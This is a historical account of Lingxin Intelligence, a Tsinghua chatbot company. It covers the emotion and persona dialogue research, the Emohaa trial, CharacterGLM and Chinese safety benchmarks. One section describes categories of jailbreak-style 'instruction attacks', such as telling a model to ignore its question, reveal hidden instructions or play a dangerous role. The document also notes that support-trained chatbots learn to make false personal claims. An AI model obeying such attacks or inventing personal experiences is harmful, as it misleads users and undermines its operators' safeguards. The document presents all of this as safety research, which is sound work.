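# Lingxin Intelligence: a Tsinghua dialogue-AI company from its founding to its years inside Zhipu

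## The Tsinghua research group and the founding of the company in 2021

Lingxin Intelligence (聆心智能) is a Beijing company that builds chatbots designed to respond to people's feelings and to play characters. The 聆心 in its name means roughly "listening to the heart", and its registered name is Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd. The company grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in late 2021. Since 2023 it has belonged to Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. These are neural networks that learn to continue text from very large amounts of it, which enables them to hold a conversation.

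For people who study AI safety, Lingxin is an early case of a company selling emotional attention from a machine. It began with mental health, where a careless reply can harm users and a soothing one may leave them dependent on the software. The researchers around it also ran early safety tests on Chinese language models, so the same small group was working on both chatbots that people would confide in and the harm chatbots can do. The public record of the company's beginnings is limited to research papers, a feature article from the university, two news reports and a few lines in Zhipu's stock-exchange prospectus.

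The central figure is Huang Minlie, who leads the Conversational AI (CoAI) group in Tsinghua's computer science department. *Minlie HUANG* (2025), a short biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), lists question answering, dialogue systems and sentiment analysis among his subjects. It credits him with more than 50 papers in leading venues and collaborations with companies including Microsoft, Google, Tencent and ExxonMobil. The biography, which does not mention Lingxin, lists him as an associate professor at Tsinghua, so he kept his university job after the company was founded and after it was sold.

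### How a dialogue model produces a reply

A neural dialogue model writes its reply one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. The network first converts the user's message into lists of numbers. From these, and from whatever it has already written, it calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It picks a word, adds it to the reply and runs the calculation again, until it picks a marker that means "stop". Suppose a user writes "I failed my exam" and the reply so far is "I'm so". The model might give "sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "happy" one of 0.02. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

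P(reply | message) = P(word 1 | message) × P(word 2 | message, word 1) × …

To train such a model, researchers feed it many real messages with the replies people wrote. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the human replies more probable. This procedure does not reward kindness or good judgement. A model trained on social media learns what people there tend to write back, and its most probable reply is often bland.

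Much of the CoAI group's work between 2018 and 2021 added one more item to the right-hand side of that formula. The model would condition its reply on both the message and a chosen emotion, character profile or counselling technique. This gave the designer some control over the reply, and it was the closest thing the company had to a technology it could sell.

### The research before the company

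The Emotional Chatting Machine (ECM) was the first of these systems to attract wide notice. Zhou, Huang and colleagues described it in *Emotional Chatting Machine* (2018). The operator picks an emotion category, and the model writes a reply in that mood. If a user complains of a terrible day and a traffic jam, the model can write a commiserating reply when set to sadness, or one that curses the traffic when set to anger.

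Three additions to an ordinary dialogue model make this work. The first is a list of numbers for each emotion category, which the network learns in training and uses at every step of writing. The second, the internal memory, holds a quantity of emotion that the model uses up as the sentence proceeds. Training penalises any that remains at the end, because the reply is meant to fully express the feeling. The third, the external memory, splits the vocabulary into emotional and ordinary words. At each step the model calculates how likely the next word is to be emotional and weights the two vocabularies accordingly.

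According to Tsinghua University's undated feature article on the group, *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?*, annotators labelled 23,000 sentences from the Chinese blogging service Weibo by hand with categories such as anger, disgust, happiness and sadness. The 2018 paper used these sentences to train a classifier, a program that assigns a category to new text. The classifier then labelled several million pairs of posts and replies to train the dialogue model, so any mistakes it made passed into the training data.

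ECM generates a reply in an emotion specified in advance. The paper does not settle which emotion suits which message, since several may be appropriate, though for someone in distress that choice is the more important problem. The feature article recalls an international stir in 2017 over a machine that could identify emotions and engage with them, which is more than the paper describes.

Also in 2018, Qian, Huang and colleagues published *Assigning Personality/Profile to a Chatting Machine for Coherent Conversation Generation*, which gave the chatbot a character instead of an emotion. The designers write a short profile with entries such as name, age and hobbies. When a message arrives, one part of the system decides whether the answer should draw on the profile and, if so, which entry to use. The model then builds the sentence outwards in both directions from that entry, so the right age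 or name is guaranteed to appear. Ordinary models of the time could give one age at the start of a chat and another five minutes later. The method addressed this problem for the few facts listed in the profile, and it was a precursor of the role-playing that Lingxin later sold.

In the 2021 paper *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Huang and colleagues defined the task of emotional support conversation, a dialogue meant to lower a person's distress. They based its structure on psychologist Clara Hill's three-stage theory of counselling. The supporter explores the problem, then comforts the person, then helps with steps to take. The order is flexible, and a conversation may skip a stage or return to one.

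To get examples, the researchers recruited crowdworkers and paired them, one as a help-seeker with a problem and the other as a supporter who had first gone through training in the method. Before each message the supporter chose a strategy from a list of eight:

- asking a question
- restating or paraphrasing what the seeker wrote
- reflecting the seeker's feelings
- self-disclosure, which means sharing a similar experience of one's own
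- affirmation and reassurance
- providing suggestions
- giving information
- "others", for greetings and anything else

The resulting dataset, ESConv, contains 1,053 English conversations with 31,410 messages in total. Seekers rated the intensity of their emotion before and after each chat.

An invented exchange shows how the labels work. A user writes that there is talk of layoffs at the warehouse and that sleep has become impossible. The supporter asks how long this has been going on, which is a question and belongs to exploration. The user answers that it has been three weeks, and that nobody at home knows. The supporter replies that it must be lonely to carry that alone, a reflection of feelings, and moves the talk into comforting. Later the supporter proposes telling one family member that evening and looking up what the employment contract provides on severance. That is a suggestion,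 in the action stage. A model that learns from such data works in two steps. It picks a strategy in view of the conversation so far, then writes a message that fits the strategy:

P(strategy | conversation) × P(message | conversation, strategy)

Liu and colleagues trained two existing English chatbots, Microsoft's DialoGPT and Facebook's BlenderBot, on the data. Crowdworkers who compared BlenderBot before and after this training preferred the later version. Their judgments, made in a single sitting, are evidence that the data improved the conversation but not that it had any clinical benefit, which the paper did not set out to measure. The training also teaches a model to make false claims about itself, because the model learns to imitate human supporters who wrote sentences such as "I lost my job once too," which may have been true of them.

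*EVA* (2021), by Zhou, Ke and colleagues, added a large Chinese dialogue model to this research. The model was open-domain, meaning it had no fixed topic or task, and had 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Trained on 1.4 billion pairs of messages and replies from Chinese social media, it was the largest Chinese dialogue model of its day. It could make fluent small talk in Chinese on almost any subject. It had no emotion setting or list of strategies, but such controls could be added to it. Huang co-wrote the paper with Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, and others, so Huang's circle and Zhipu's were already working together in the year Lingxin began.

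All these systems are small by later standards, but they show what the group knew how to do by the autumn of 2021. No public document identifies which of the systems' code or data went into Lingxin's products.

### Registration and founders

Lingxin was legally established on 19 November 2021. This date is the most reliable fact about the founding because it comes from the list of subsidiaries in the accountants' report in Zhipu's prospectus. The same entry gives the company's capital as RMB5,052,631, but that figure is from around the end of 2025, so it does not show how much the founders invested.

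It is less clear who founded the company. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, named only Huang and dated the founding to late 2021, relaying a September 2023 report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. According to a Tsinghua University article, Huang launched the company with "another Tsinghua researcher", whom the article does not name. TechNode also lists Zhipu among the investors in the company's first, or angel, round in 2021.

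Other names first appear in August 2023. Zheng (2023), *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型,使AI兼具“智商”与“情商*, a report on a Lingxin product launch, quotes Zhang Yijia as chief executive, Zheng Shuliang as co-founder, and Zhang Yuwei, whose title translates as lead product creator. (The reporter, Zheng Xiangqi, shares the co-founder's surname.) As a co-founder, Zheng Shuliang was presumably there at the beginning. Zhang Yijia and Zhang Yuwei could have joined at any point in the 21 months before the article.

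Searches for Zhang Yijia and Zheng Shuliang found no account of their training or earlier careers. Either of them might be the unnamed Tsinghua researcher, or it might be someone else. The accounts agree that Huang founded the company, but none lists a position or shareholding for him, and the launch report does not mention him. Most likely, as is common in university start-ups, the professor supplied the research and reputation while others ran the business. This is a guess based on who speaks for the company, and no document confirms it.

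### What the company was for

No statement of purpose from 2021 has come to light. There are two later ones, and they differ in emphasis.

In the university's feature article, Huang argued that chatbots could make mental health support cheaper and easier to get at a time when health systems were badly stretched. The group was then developing a support chatbot called Emohaa, and the start-up's job was to bring the group's models to market. Huang thought chatbots should for now operate under human supervision, and he stressed methods that detect early signs of depression or suicidal thoughts. He said the software should help people understand their problems and get on better with others, rather than have them depend on the chatbots and "consider them their best friends". It was still unclear how anyone would monitor that, according to the article.

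The company's statements in August 2023 suggest it was aiming for a wider market. Zhang Yijia told Zheng that agents in an age of artificial general intelligence will need "both machine intelligence and human-like intelligence", and that Lingxin would serve individual users and businesses and work with partners to take its model into more industries. Zhang Yuwei spoke of giving users companionship as well as practical help. The article's examples are language practice, games, entertainment and virtual friends to confide in. These plans don't directly contradict Huang's stated aim for users to need the chatbot less, since a person can have a virtual friend without depending on it. But a business that sells companionship earns more when people keep coming back.

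Lingxin's own term for its product was "super-anthropomorphic model" (超拟人大模型). 拟人 means to give something human form or character, and 超 means "super" or "beyond". Zheng Shuliang explained that such a model can work as an assistant or an encyclopedia and can also take on a different character for each user, to meet a wish for conversation and company. In practice, the term covers a stable personality, a memory for details from earlier conversations, and replies that follow the user's mood. The 2018 and 2021 papers address the same concerns, which Lingxin now pursued with a large language model. There is no test for whether a model qualifies as super-anthropomorphic, and the term does not imply that the software feels anything. Lingxin applied it most prominently to CharacterGLM, its role-playing model of August 2023.

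### Was Lingxin a Tsinghua spinoff?

Lingxin was a Tsinghua spin-off in the loose sense of the word. Its founder led the university group whose research the company set out to sell, and Tsinghua itself publicised the venture. Zheng describes Lingxin as "incubated from" the university's computer science department and reports that Zheng Shuliang credited the CoAI group's years of work on empathetic dialogue. Lingxin and the group kept working together after the founding. TechNode reports that they jointly developed a model called Echo in 2023, and the CharacterGLM paper has authors from both.

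"Spinoff" can also mean, more strictly, a company that holds a licence to the university's inventions or in which the university owns shares. No licence from Tsinghua to Lingxin has come to light, nor has any shareholding by the university or one of its holding companies. The word "incubated" doesn't show whether either existed, because Chinese universities and science parks use it for anything from cheap office space to an equity stake. Such arrangements do appear in public records if the company later goes public. Zhipu's prospectus, for instance, records that one early investor paid for its shares in Zhipu with intellectual property that appraisers valued at about RMB20 million. Lingxin may have had a similar agreement that nobody published, or its founders may have built on papers and datasets that anyone could download.

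## First products and safety tests, 2022 to mid-2023

Emohaa, the mental-health chatbot that Huang described in the university's article, is the best documented of Lingxin's early projects. By September 2022 the CoAI group and the company had put it on the messaging app WeChat and tested it in a randomised trial. Over the following months they released a general dialogue model and a website for inventing characters, and the group began scoring language models on how often they gave harmful replies.

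### How Emohaa worked

Emohaa consisted of two chatbots, called CBT-Bot and ES-Bot in *A chatbot for mental health support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). CBT-Bot drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to notice and question the thoughts behind a low mood. It followed a script rather than generating its own sentences, and users chose their answers from a menu.

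Part of that script is a guided diary with more than 20 writing exercises, which users fill in step by step. The rest trains them to catch "automatic thoughts", the quick and often irrational conclusions that a trigger sets off. The program describes a situation, such as a friend not answering a message all day (an invented example), and asks how best to approach it and how confident the user is in the answer. It then shows the answer its designers consider correct, perhaps that the friend may be busy. Afterwards the user reports a mood and picks words for it from a list.

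ES-Bot holds an open conversation. The researchers built it on EVA2.0, the successor to the group's EVA model, and trained it on a Chinese translation of the ESConv conversations, including the strategy labels. The model could take in only 128 words at a time, which probably explains why some users complained that it forgot what they had told it.

A separate classifier checks each message for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, the platform gives the user contact details for professional help. The paper reports no error rate for this classifier. The trial was also a poor test of it, because the researchers had already referred elsewhere the people they judged at risk of suicide.

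### The Emohaa trial

The team recruited participants through online posters, which colleagues and friends shared on social media. Of the 412 people who registered, 301 met the criteria of being adults who had a smartphone, were not in therapy and had no physical illness. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups, then removed 16 people at risk of suicide and 38 who had not finished the first questionnaire. That left 247 people: 72 who used CBT-Bot alone, 70 who used both bots, and 105 in a control group that waited a month for a mindfulness course.

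The programme ran for 21 days. Users had to complete a thinking exercise and a diary entry every day, and those with both bots also had to chat with ES-Bot daily. Staff checked every three days and contacted anyone who fell behind. They caught three people repeatedly sending the same message to meet the quota. Even so, participants averaged only seven chat sessions.

Nearly half the participants, 113 of 247, gave no answers at the end of the study. *Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2022), a preprint by Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, gives the number who stayed in each group. Based on those numbers, the dropout rate was 47% in the group using CBT-Bot alone, 56% in the group using both bots, which included the open chat, and 38% in the control group.

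Participants completed four standard self-report questionnaires: PHQ-9 for depression, GAD-7 for anxiety, PANAS for positive and negative mood, and ISI for insomnia. The main analysis included every participant and replaced each missing answer with that person's last available one. The table gives average scores before and after, and higher scores are worse in every row. The p-value is the probability of group differences at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Eta squared (η²) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that those differences explain.

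| Measure | CBT-Bot only | Both bots | Control | p | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 17.32 → 16.15 | 16.64 → 15.15 | 15.67 → 16.65 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| Anxiety | 16.72 → 14.69 | 16.34 → 14.12 | 15.83 → 14.45 | 0.556 | 0.006 |
| Negative mood | 23.33 → 21.07 | 22.98 → 20.81 | 21.25 → 22.89 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| Insomnia | 17.22 → 15.29 | 17.05 → 16.31 | 15.53 → 15.97 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

Depression, negative mood and insomnia changed differently across the groups, but according to the paper, the effects on depression and insomnia were relatively small. Anxiety fell in all three groups, including the waitlist group. The trial found no effect on positive mood. The two versions of Emohaa did not differ significantly at the end of the programme.

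Differences between the groups at the start further weaken these results. The control group, which received nothing, began with lower depression, negative mood and insomnia scores than the others, though the differences just missed statistical significance. High scores tend to fall on a second measurement and low ones to rise, with or without treatment. At the end, the CBT-Bot group scored only half a point lower on depression than the control group, and the group with both bots slept slightly worse than the control group.

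The participants were also less depressed than the paper suggests. It scores each of the nine depression questions from 1 to 4 instead of the usual 0 to 3. Subtracting nine points from the starting average of 16.43 gives 7.43, which is in the mild range, though the paper describes it as moderate.

In the preprint, Sabour and colleagues analysed only the 134 people who finished the study, and found an η² of 0.23 for Emohaa's effect on depression and a significant benefit for anxiety. With the drop-outs included, the η² for depression fell to 0.05 and the benefit for anxiety disappeared. Tsinghua University's feature article, which relies on the preprint, still lists anxiety among the symptoms that Emohaa reduced.

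Filling gaps with old answers does not correct for dropouts, since anyone who left because they felt worse is counted as unchanged. The researchers found no significant differences at the start between those who left and those who stayed. They also tested whether the answers were missing purely by chance. The result, p < 0.001, is evidence against chance, but the researchers interpreted it as evidence for chance.

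Three weeks after the programme, 43 people from the two Emohaa groups answered again. Insomnia had returned to its starting level among those who used only CBT-Bot but had kept improving among those who used both bots. Huang suggested in the university's article that free conversation might help people process their emotions. The study no longer had a control group by then, and Sabour and colleagues concede that too few people replied to establish that ES-Bot adds any benefit.

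The trial supports, at most, a small short-term benefit from a supervised programme among mildly distressed volunteers. It cannot isolate the effect of ES-Bot, the open chatbot and the part closest to what Lingxin later sold, because nobody used it alone. The researchers left out an ES-Bot-only group because they thought generative models were still too incoherent for a fair comparison. Participants also knew whether they had been given a chatbot or put on a waiting list, which can affect how people rate their own mood.

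Four of the preprint's eight authors list Lingxin as an affiliation, which gave them an obvious interest in the outcome. One of the four, Huang, lists both Lingxin and Tsinghua. This is stronger evidence of Huang's role in the company than any of the press reports, though it doesn't include a job title. Another, Yuwei Zhang, is probably the Zhang Yuwei who appeared as lead product creator in August 2023. If so, Zhang had joined by September 2022.

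Research on mental-health chatbots has since grown to hundreds of studies, and Emohaa still appears in it. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 scoping review, lists Emohaa's suicide-risk classifier and human monitoring among its safeguards. The review gives the trial's length as eight weeks, but the trial paper gives it as 21 days. The review also includes a 2025 survey of people in Germany who had chosen to use Clare R, a voice and text chatbot. Such a survey can describe users but cannot establish that the chatbot helped them, so the random assignment in Emohaa's trial remains a strength. However, Emohaa used a small model with a very short memory, so its results are weak evidence of how current chatbots help or harm people.

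### OPD and AI Utopia

In November 2022 the CoAI group and Lingxin jointly released OPD, an open-domain Chinese dialogue model with 6.3 billion parameters. The announcement, *大规模、高性能,清华、聆心智能推出中文开放域对话预训练开源模型OPD* (2022), a column on the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, called OPD the largest open-source Chinese dialogue model in the world. The developers had discarded about 90% of their raw data and trained on the remaining 70 gigabytes. In the developers' own tests, 15 people held conversations of at least 16 turns with OPD and its rivals, and preferred OPD overall. The developers planned to train it to offer emotional comfort later.

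AI Utopia (AI乌托邦) followed in December 2022. Users typed a short description of a character and then chatted with it. Yang (2023), in the EqualOcean business news article *Lingxin Intelligence Completes the PreA round of Financing*, called AI Utopia the company's first product, although Emohaa was already public. The article also reported a new investment round led by SEE Fund, without giving the amount.

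According to the same article, Lingxin had worked with Haoxinqing, a psychology platform, on what it called China's first AI "psychological companion digital human", and with the car brand Beyonca on an in-car assistant. The article reads much like a company announcement and gives no user numbers for these products. Zheng said another partner, the children's education company iHuman, put a question-answering product online in the first quarter of 2023.

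### The 2023 safety assessment

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model gives harmful, illegal or biased answers to a fixed set of prompts. In April 2023, Sun, Zhang and colleagues published one for Chinese in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*. It used 8,881 prompts written by crowdworkers, who earned double pay for each prompt that drew an unsafe reply. About a quarter of the prompts were public.

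Of the total, 6,087 prompts cover eight ordinary scenarios: insults, discrimination, crime, sensitive (mainly political) topics, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. The 533 mental-health prompts test for replies that encourage suicide or cause panic or anxiety, the kind of failure that would matter most in a product like Emohaa.

The other 2,794 prompts are "instruction attacks", designed to make a model misbehave. Some tell it to ignore the original question or to reveal its hidden instructions. Others assign it a dangerous role, set it a task on an unsafe topic, build a prejudiced assumption into a question, or ask for harmful information on the pretext of avoiding it.

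Each model answered every prompt once. A second language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, then judged whether the answer was safe. The score for a scenario is the percentage of safe answers, and the overall score is the plain average of the 14 scenarios:

S = (sum of the 8 ordinary scores + sum of the 6 attack scores) / 14

MiniChat, a 10-billion-parameter model credited on the leaderboard to "CoAI & Lingxin", averaged 97.07 on the ordinary scenarios and 85.65 on the attacks. The overall score weights these averages 8 to 6, giving MiniChat 92.18 and fourth place. ChatGPT led with 98.37, followed by two versions of ChatGLM, from Zhipu and another Tsinghua group, with 96.91 and 96.81. OPD scored 46.74. Sun and colleagues observed the same general gap between models trained to follow instructions and older conversational ones.

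They tested 15 models and concluded that attacks always produced lower scores than ordinary prompts. The published snapshot of their leaderboard, which covers 12 models, contradicts this. The six safest models scored lower on attacks than on ordinary prompts, but the six least safe, including OPD, scored higher. Perhaps a model that rarely refuses anything has little resistance for an attack to overcome.

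The use of InstructGPT as the judge is another weakness. The paper does not report how often InstructGPT agreed with human raters. It also uses that name for text-davinci-003, which is on the leaderboard, so that model may have judged its own answers. And the group ranked its own models alongside competitors', though the leaderboard states who made each one.

### SafetyBench and later tests

Zhang, Lei and colleagues released *SafetyBench* in September 2023, a month after CharacterGLM, but it continues the same work. They replaced open prompts with 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, so that scoring needed no judge. They kept seven of the eight scenarios and dropped sensitive topics, because the right answer to a political question might differ between the two languages.

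About 2,000 questions came from exams, including Chinese middle-school papers on health, morality and law. ChatGPT drafted about 3,500 more, which people checked, and the rest came from existing datasets. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give about 37%.

GPT-4 came first among 25 models, scoring 89.2% in Chinese and 88.9% in English without worked examples. GPT-3.5-turbo followed with 80.4% and 78.8%. Several Chinese companies' models refused questions containing sensitive keywords, so the researchers also made a filtered set of 2,100 Chinese questions. On that set, Zhipu's ChatGLM2 scored 86.8%, close to GPT-4's 89.7%. GPT-4's lead may be partly due to quality control, because the researchers rechecked only the questions it had missed and removed or corrected the faulty ones. Faulty questions that had lowered other models' scores could remain if GPT-4's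 answers matched the answer key.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that choose safe answers to multiple-choice questions also give safe answers in their own words. They rewrote 70 hard questions as ordinary requests and checked the replies of six models by hand. The models ranked similarly on both tests, with a correlation of 0.91 between multiple-choice scores and safe replies to open requests, but the percentages were very different. Baichuan-chat-13B chose correctly 22.9% of the time but gave safe open replies 75.7% of the time. The researchers argue that the multiple-choice questions expose weaknesses that would not show in a free conversation. The result also means that a company cannot use a SafetyBench score to estimate how often its chatbot will harm someone.

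*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) describes SafetyBench as a diagnostic of safety knowledge and cites evidence that models can change their answers when the options are reordered. Newer Chinese tests are larger or combine methods. *ChineseSafe* (2024) has 205,034 examples and found models particularly weak on physical and mental health. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) tests both whether a model recognises risky content and whether it refuses risky questions, across 31 categories. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used CHiSafetyBench rather than either of the CoAI group's benchmarks.

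The 2023 scenarios and attacks remain a reference point, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) summarises them as one of the repository's frameworks of AI risk. In China, the state research institute CAICT has invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. China now also has a national safety standard, although the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, questions how enforceable its stricter measures are.

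### Lingxin's part in the safety work

The affiliations suggest that the university group did the testing and Lingxin supplied models to test. The April 2023 assessment has five authors, who all list only Tsinghua, including Huang, who had also listed Lingxin on the Emohaa preprint seven months earlier. SafetyBench adds authors from Peking University, Northwest Minzu University and China Mobile, but none from Lingxin. The company's name appears in the assessment only on the leaderboard, beside MiniChat and OPD. A footnote links MiniChat to AI Utopia's web address, so MiniChat was probably the model behind that product, or an early version of it. Huang led the group and worked with the company, so Lingxin presumably had easy access to the results, but no document describes the company using them.

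No Lingxin statement from this period gives a commercial reason for measuring harmful replies. The OPD announcement comes closest, with a plan to release separate models for scoring a dialogue's informativeness, relevance, consistency and safety. Sun and colleagues do give a business reason, that insulting replies drive users away, but they were writing as university researchers. A psychology platform or a children's education company would surely want assurance about what a chatbot might tell its users, though neither Haoxinqing nor iHuman is on record as asking for it.

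AI Utopia's appeal was that users could describe any character and have the model speak as that character, which gave the company a more specific reason to care about safety. Sun and colleagues count role-play instructions among their six types of attack, because a model that plays an extremist too faithfully will produce an extremist's opinions. MiniChat's score of 85.65 is an average over all six types, so it does not measure role play alone.

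## CharacterGLM, the role-playing model of August 2023

Lingxin built CharacterGLM on the same idea as AI Utopia, a chatbot that plays whatever character the user describes, but used a much larger model. The company announced it in early August 2023 with Zhipu as its partner. Zhipu supplied a base model from its GLM family, and Lingxin adapted it for role play. The fullest account of the launch is Zheng's article for the Chinese news outlet Huanqiu, timestamped 5 August.

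### What Lingxin claimed at the launch

Co-founder Zheng Shuliang credited the model with six abilities: personality, knowledge, capability, social behaviour, growth and values. These are company claims, and the article cites no tests of them. "Capability" covers humanlike reasoning, and gestures and facial expressions, which the model writes out as stage directions. "Social behaviour" means replies that suit the user's mood, and "growth" means that a character develops over time.

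The most concrete claim concerns memory, which Lingxin counted under knowledge. During a chat, the system extracts facts from both sides of the conversation and saves them in a private database. It consults these facts, along with the character's description, when it writes later replies. If a user mentions in May that her dog is called Doudou, that message may be out of reach by June, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The system can look up the name in the database and give it to the model again. Zheng Shuliang said this avoids "catastrophic forgetting", a term researchers normally use for a network losing old skills when it trains on new data. The article does not explain how long the database keeps facts about users, or whether users can delete them.

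A technical paper, *CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), followed in November. It does not describe the database, and it lists long-term memory and the growth of characters among the problems for future work, though Lingxin had advertised both three months earlier. Seven of the paper's 17 authors give Lingxin as an affiliation, including Huang and a Yijia Zhang who is presumably the chief executive, so some of the company's own people still considered these problems unsolved.

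### From a profile to a reply

Zhou and colleagues describe a character by its attributes, which mainly affect the content of its replies, and its behaviours, which mainly affect their tone. The attributes are identity, interests, viewpoints, experiences, achievements, social relationships and others such as skills. Behaviours include catchphrases, dialect, favourite words, and a gentle or cold manner. Crowdworkers rewrote each profile as prose, which the model receives before the conversation. Every word the model generates therefore also depends on the profile, as it depended on the chosen emotion or strategy in the group's earlier models.

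The CoAI group's 2018 method forced the right name or age into the sentence. CharacterGLM's profile only makes fitting words more probable, without guaranteeing them, but it can include traits that would not fit in a table of facts, such as modesty.

*CharacterGLM-6B*, Tsinghua CoAI's download page for the smallest version, includes a sample profile of Su Mengyuan, a singer and actress who became famous through a talent show. She studied at a music academy, writes her own songs and likes to use the words "we" and "together". A second description covers the user's character, Lu Xingchen, a film director whom Su respects as a mentor, and the user then types "Hello".

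The page doesn't include a reply, but one in character might be "Hello, Director Lu! Shall we go through the new song together?" The respectful greeting would come from the description of the user, the song from Su's attributes, and "we" and "together" from her behaviours. Without the profiles, a general assistant would probably return the greeting and offer to help.

### The training conversations

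Zhou and colleagues argue that general assistants make poor companions partly because they learn from short, task-focused exchanges. The team gathered Chinese dialogues from four sources to train CharacterGLM on longer, more personal conversations.

For the first source, crowdworkers chatted in pairs. One chose a familiar character and wrote its profile, while the other played someone from the character's world or simply a user. For the second, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated profiles for both speakers, then a topic and a dialogue. The model's Chinese read like formal writing, so workers reworded it to sound like speech. For the third, workers extracted two-person dialogues by hand from novels and scripts. The team trained a prototype on this material and gave it to a group of early users, who edited any reply they disliked until it satisfied them. Those corrected chats became the fourth source,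 in a step the paper calls "self-refinement".

The characters fall into four categories: celebrities, daily life, games and videos, and "virtual love". The last includes an "overbearing boss" and a "goddess", so the team trained the model for romance, among other uses.

The team then fine-tuned Zhipu's ChatGLM by continuing its training on the new dialogues, each preceded by its profile. They also used Claude-2, a model from the American company Anthropic, to summarise, paraphrase and restyle the profiles. The same dialogue could then appear with several versions of its profile, which should make the model less sensitive to how a user words a profile.

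The models have 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters. The paper does not give the size of the full training set. The part chosen for release contains 1,034 dialogues with 250 characters, all from the paired crowdworkers, and averages about 16 rounds per dialogue. The team offered the larger models only through an online service. Tsinghua CoAI uploaded the smallest model on 1 February 2024, according to the upload history of its *CharacterGLM-6B* (2024) page. The company's own page, LingxinAI's *CharacterGLM-6b*, only directs visitors to the university group's copy.

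### The human evaluation

Ten annotators each created two characters and talked to every model for at least 20 turns. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for consistency with the profile, human-likeness, engagement (how well the replies held their interest), quality, safety and factual correctness, and an overall mark. The ten models compared with CharacterGLM included general assistants and two other Chinese role-playing models, MiniMax and Alibaba's Xingchen. The table shows some of the averages.

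| Model | Overall | Consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM-66B | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax | 4.10 | 4.18 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.23 | 3.38 | 5.00 |
| CharacterGLM-12B | 3.33 | 3.94 | 3.36 | 3.21 | 4.92 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 3.08 | 3.73 | 3.49 | 2.92 | 4.92 |
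| Claude-2 | 3.00 | 3.35 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 4.88 |
| ChatGLM2 | 2.64 | 2.73 | 2.33 | 2.62 | 4.74 |

The largest model, CharacterGLM-66B, had the highest overall rating, but its lead over GPT-4 was very small. Ten annotators with two characters each should produce 20 ratings per model, but 20 whole-number ratings cannot average 4.21, the score reported for CharacterGLM-66B. Every overall average in the paper is consistent with 39 ratings. If there were 39, CharacterGLM-66B received 164 points in total and GPT-4 received 162. The paper reports no margin of error and no measure of agreement between annotators. The 6-billion-parameter version, which anyone could download, beat only Claude-2 and ChatGLM2.

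The annotators also marked faults in each reply, and these results showed that CharacterGLM-66B's advantage over GPT-4 was livelier conversation. It repeated itself in only 5.3% of replies, compared with 17.3% for GPT-4. But it stepped out of character more than twice as often, in 8.0% of replies compared with 3.5%.

Zhou and colleagues calculated a single score by adding the rates of five of the faults and subtracting the share of replies that actively moved the conversation on. Lower scores are better, and CharacterGLM-66B scored 15.7, compared with 22.8 for MiniMax and 29.3 for GPT-4. The formula gives every fault equal weight, so contradicting the profile raises the score as much as being dull does.

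In a second experiment, annotators saw replies from two models side by side and picked one to continue the chat. Against GPT-4, CharacterGLM-66B won 44% of the turns and lost 45%. It did best with virtual-love characters, winning 55% and losing 41%, and worst with celebrities, winning 35% and losing 43%. Zhou and colleagues attributed the virtual-love result to the GPT models' more neutral stance.

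The CharacterGLM paper also reports that the model overtook MiniMax as conversations went on, trailing by 3 percentage points in the first five turns and leading by 7 in turns 16 to 20. It presents this as a sign of strength in long-term interaction, but twenty turns is only one sitting. Both models also continued from whichever reply had won, so the experiment cannot show how well either recovers from its own mistakes.

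### What the evaluation leaves untested

Zhou and colleagues did not test the 66-billion-parameter ChatGLM with the same profiles before fine-tuning, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the role-play data and how much from the model's size. Size clearly mattered, since the two smaller versions had the same kind of training and scored about a point lower.

The safety ratings are not very informative, because most models scored close to 5. Annotators chatted with characters they had made up, and the paper does not mention any attempt to provoke harmful replies. The CoAI group had published a test with role-play attacks that April, but the paper reports no CharacterGLM score on it.

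One of the paper's samples suggests what such marks can miss, because it treats bullying as courtship but contains little that would trigger a content filter. The character, Qin Yan, bullied the user at school because he had a crush on her, and has now come to apologise. CharacterGLM has him pull her into his arms, cover her eyes and list what he did, including putting bugs in her cup and pulling her hair. In the next reply he explains that he thought she would find it cute. The annotator preferred CharacterGLM to MiniMax at every turn shown, and Zhou and colleagues present the exchange as an example of humanlike emotion.

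The paper's largest gap is that it does not measure whether users felt less lonely afterwards or came to rely on the chatbot, even though its stated aim is to satisfy "inherent social desires and emotional needs". It counts engagement as a success. Huang had warned against software that people come to consider their best friend, so a high engagement score should have been a reason for him to look at dependence as well.

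### How later tests judge role play

Free conversation is a slow way to test a character, and many traits never come up in it. *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses questions tailored to each quality it measures. For example, a tester could check whether an ancient poet stays in period by asking for the poet's phone number. The researchers also trained a model, CharacterJudge, to score the answers in place of human annotators, and found that it scored them better than other automatic judges, including GPT-4.

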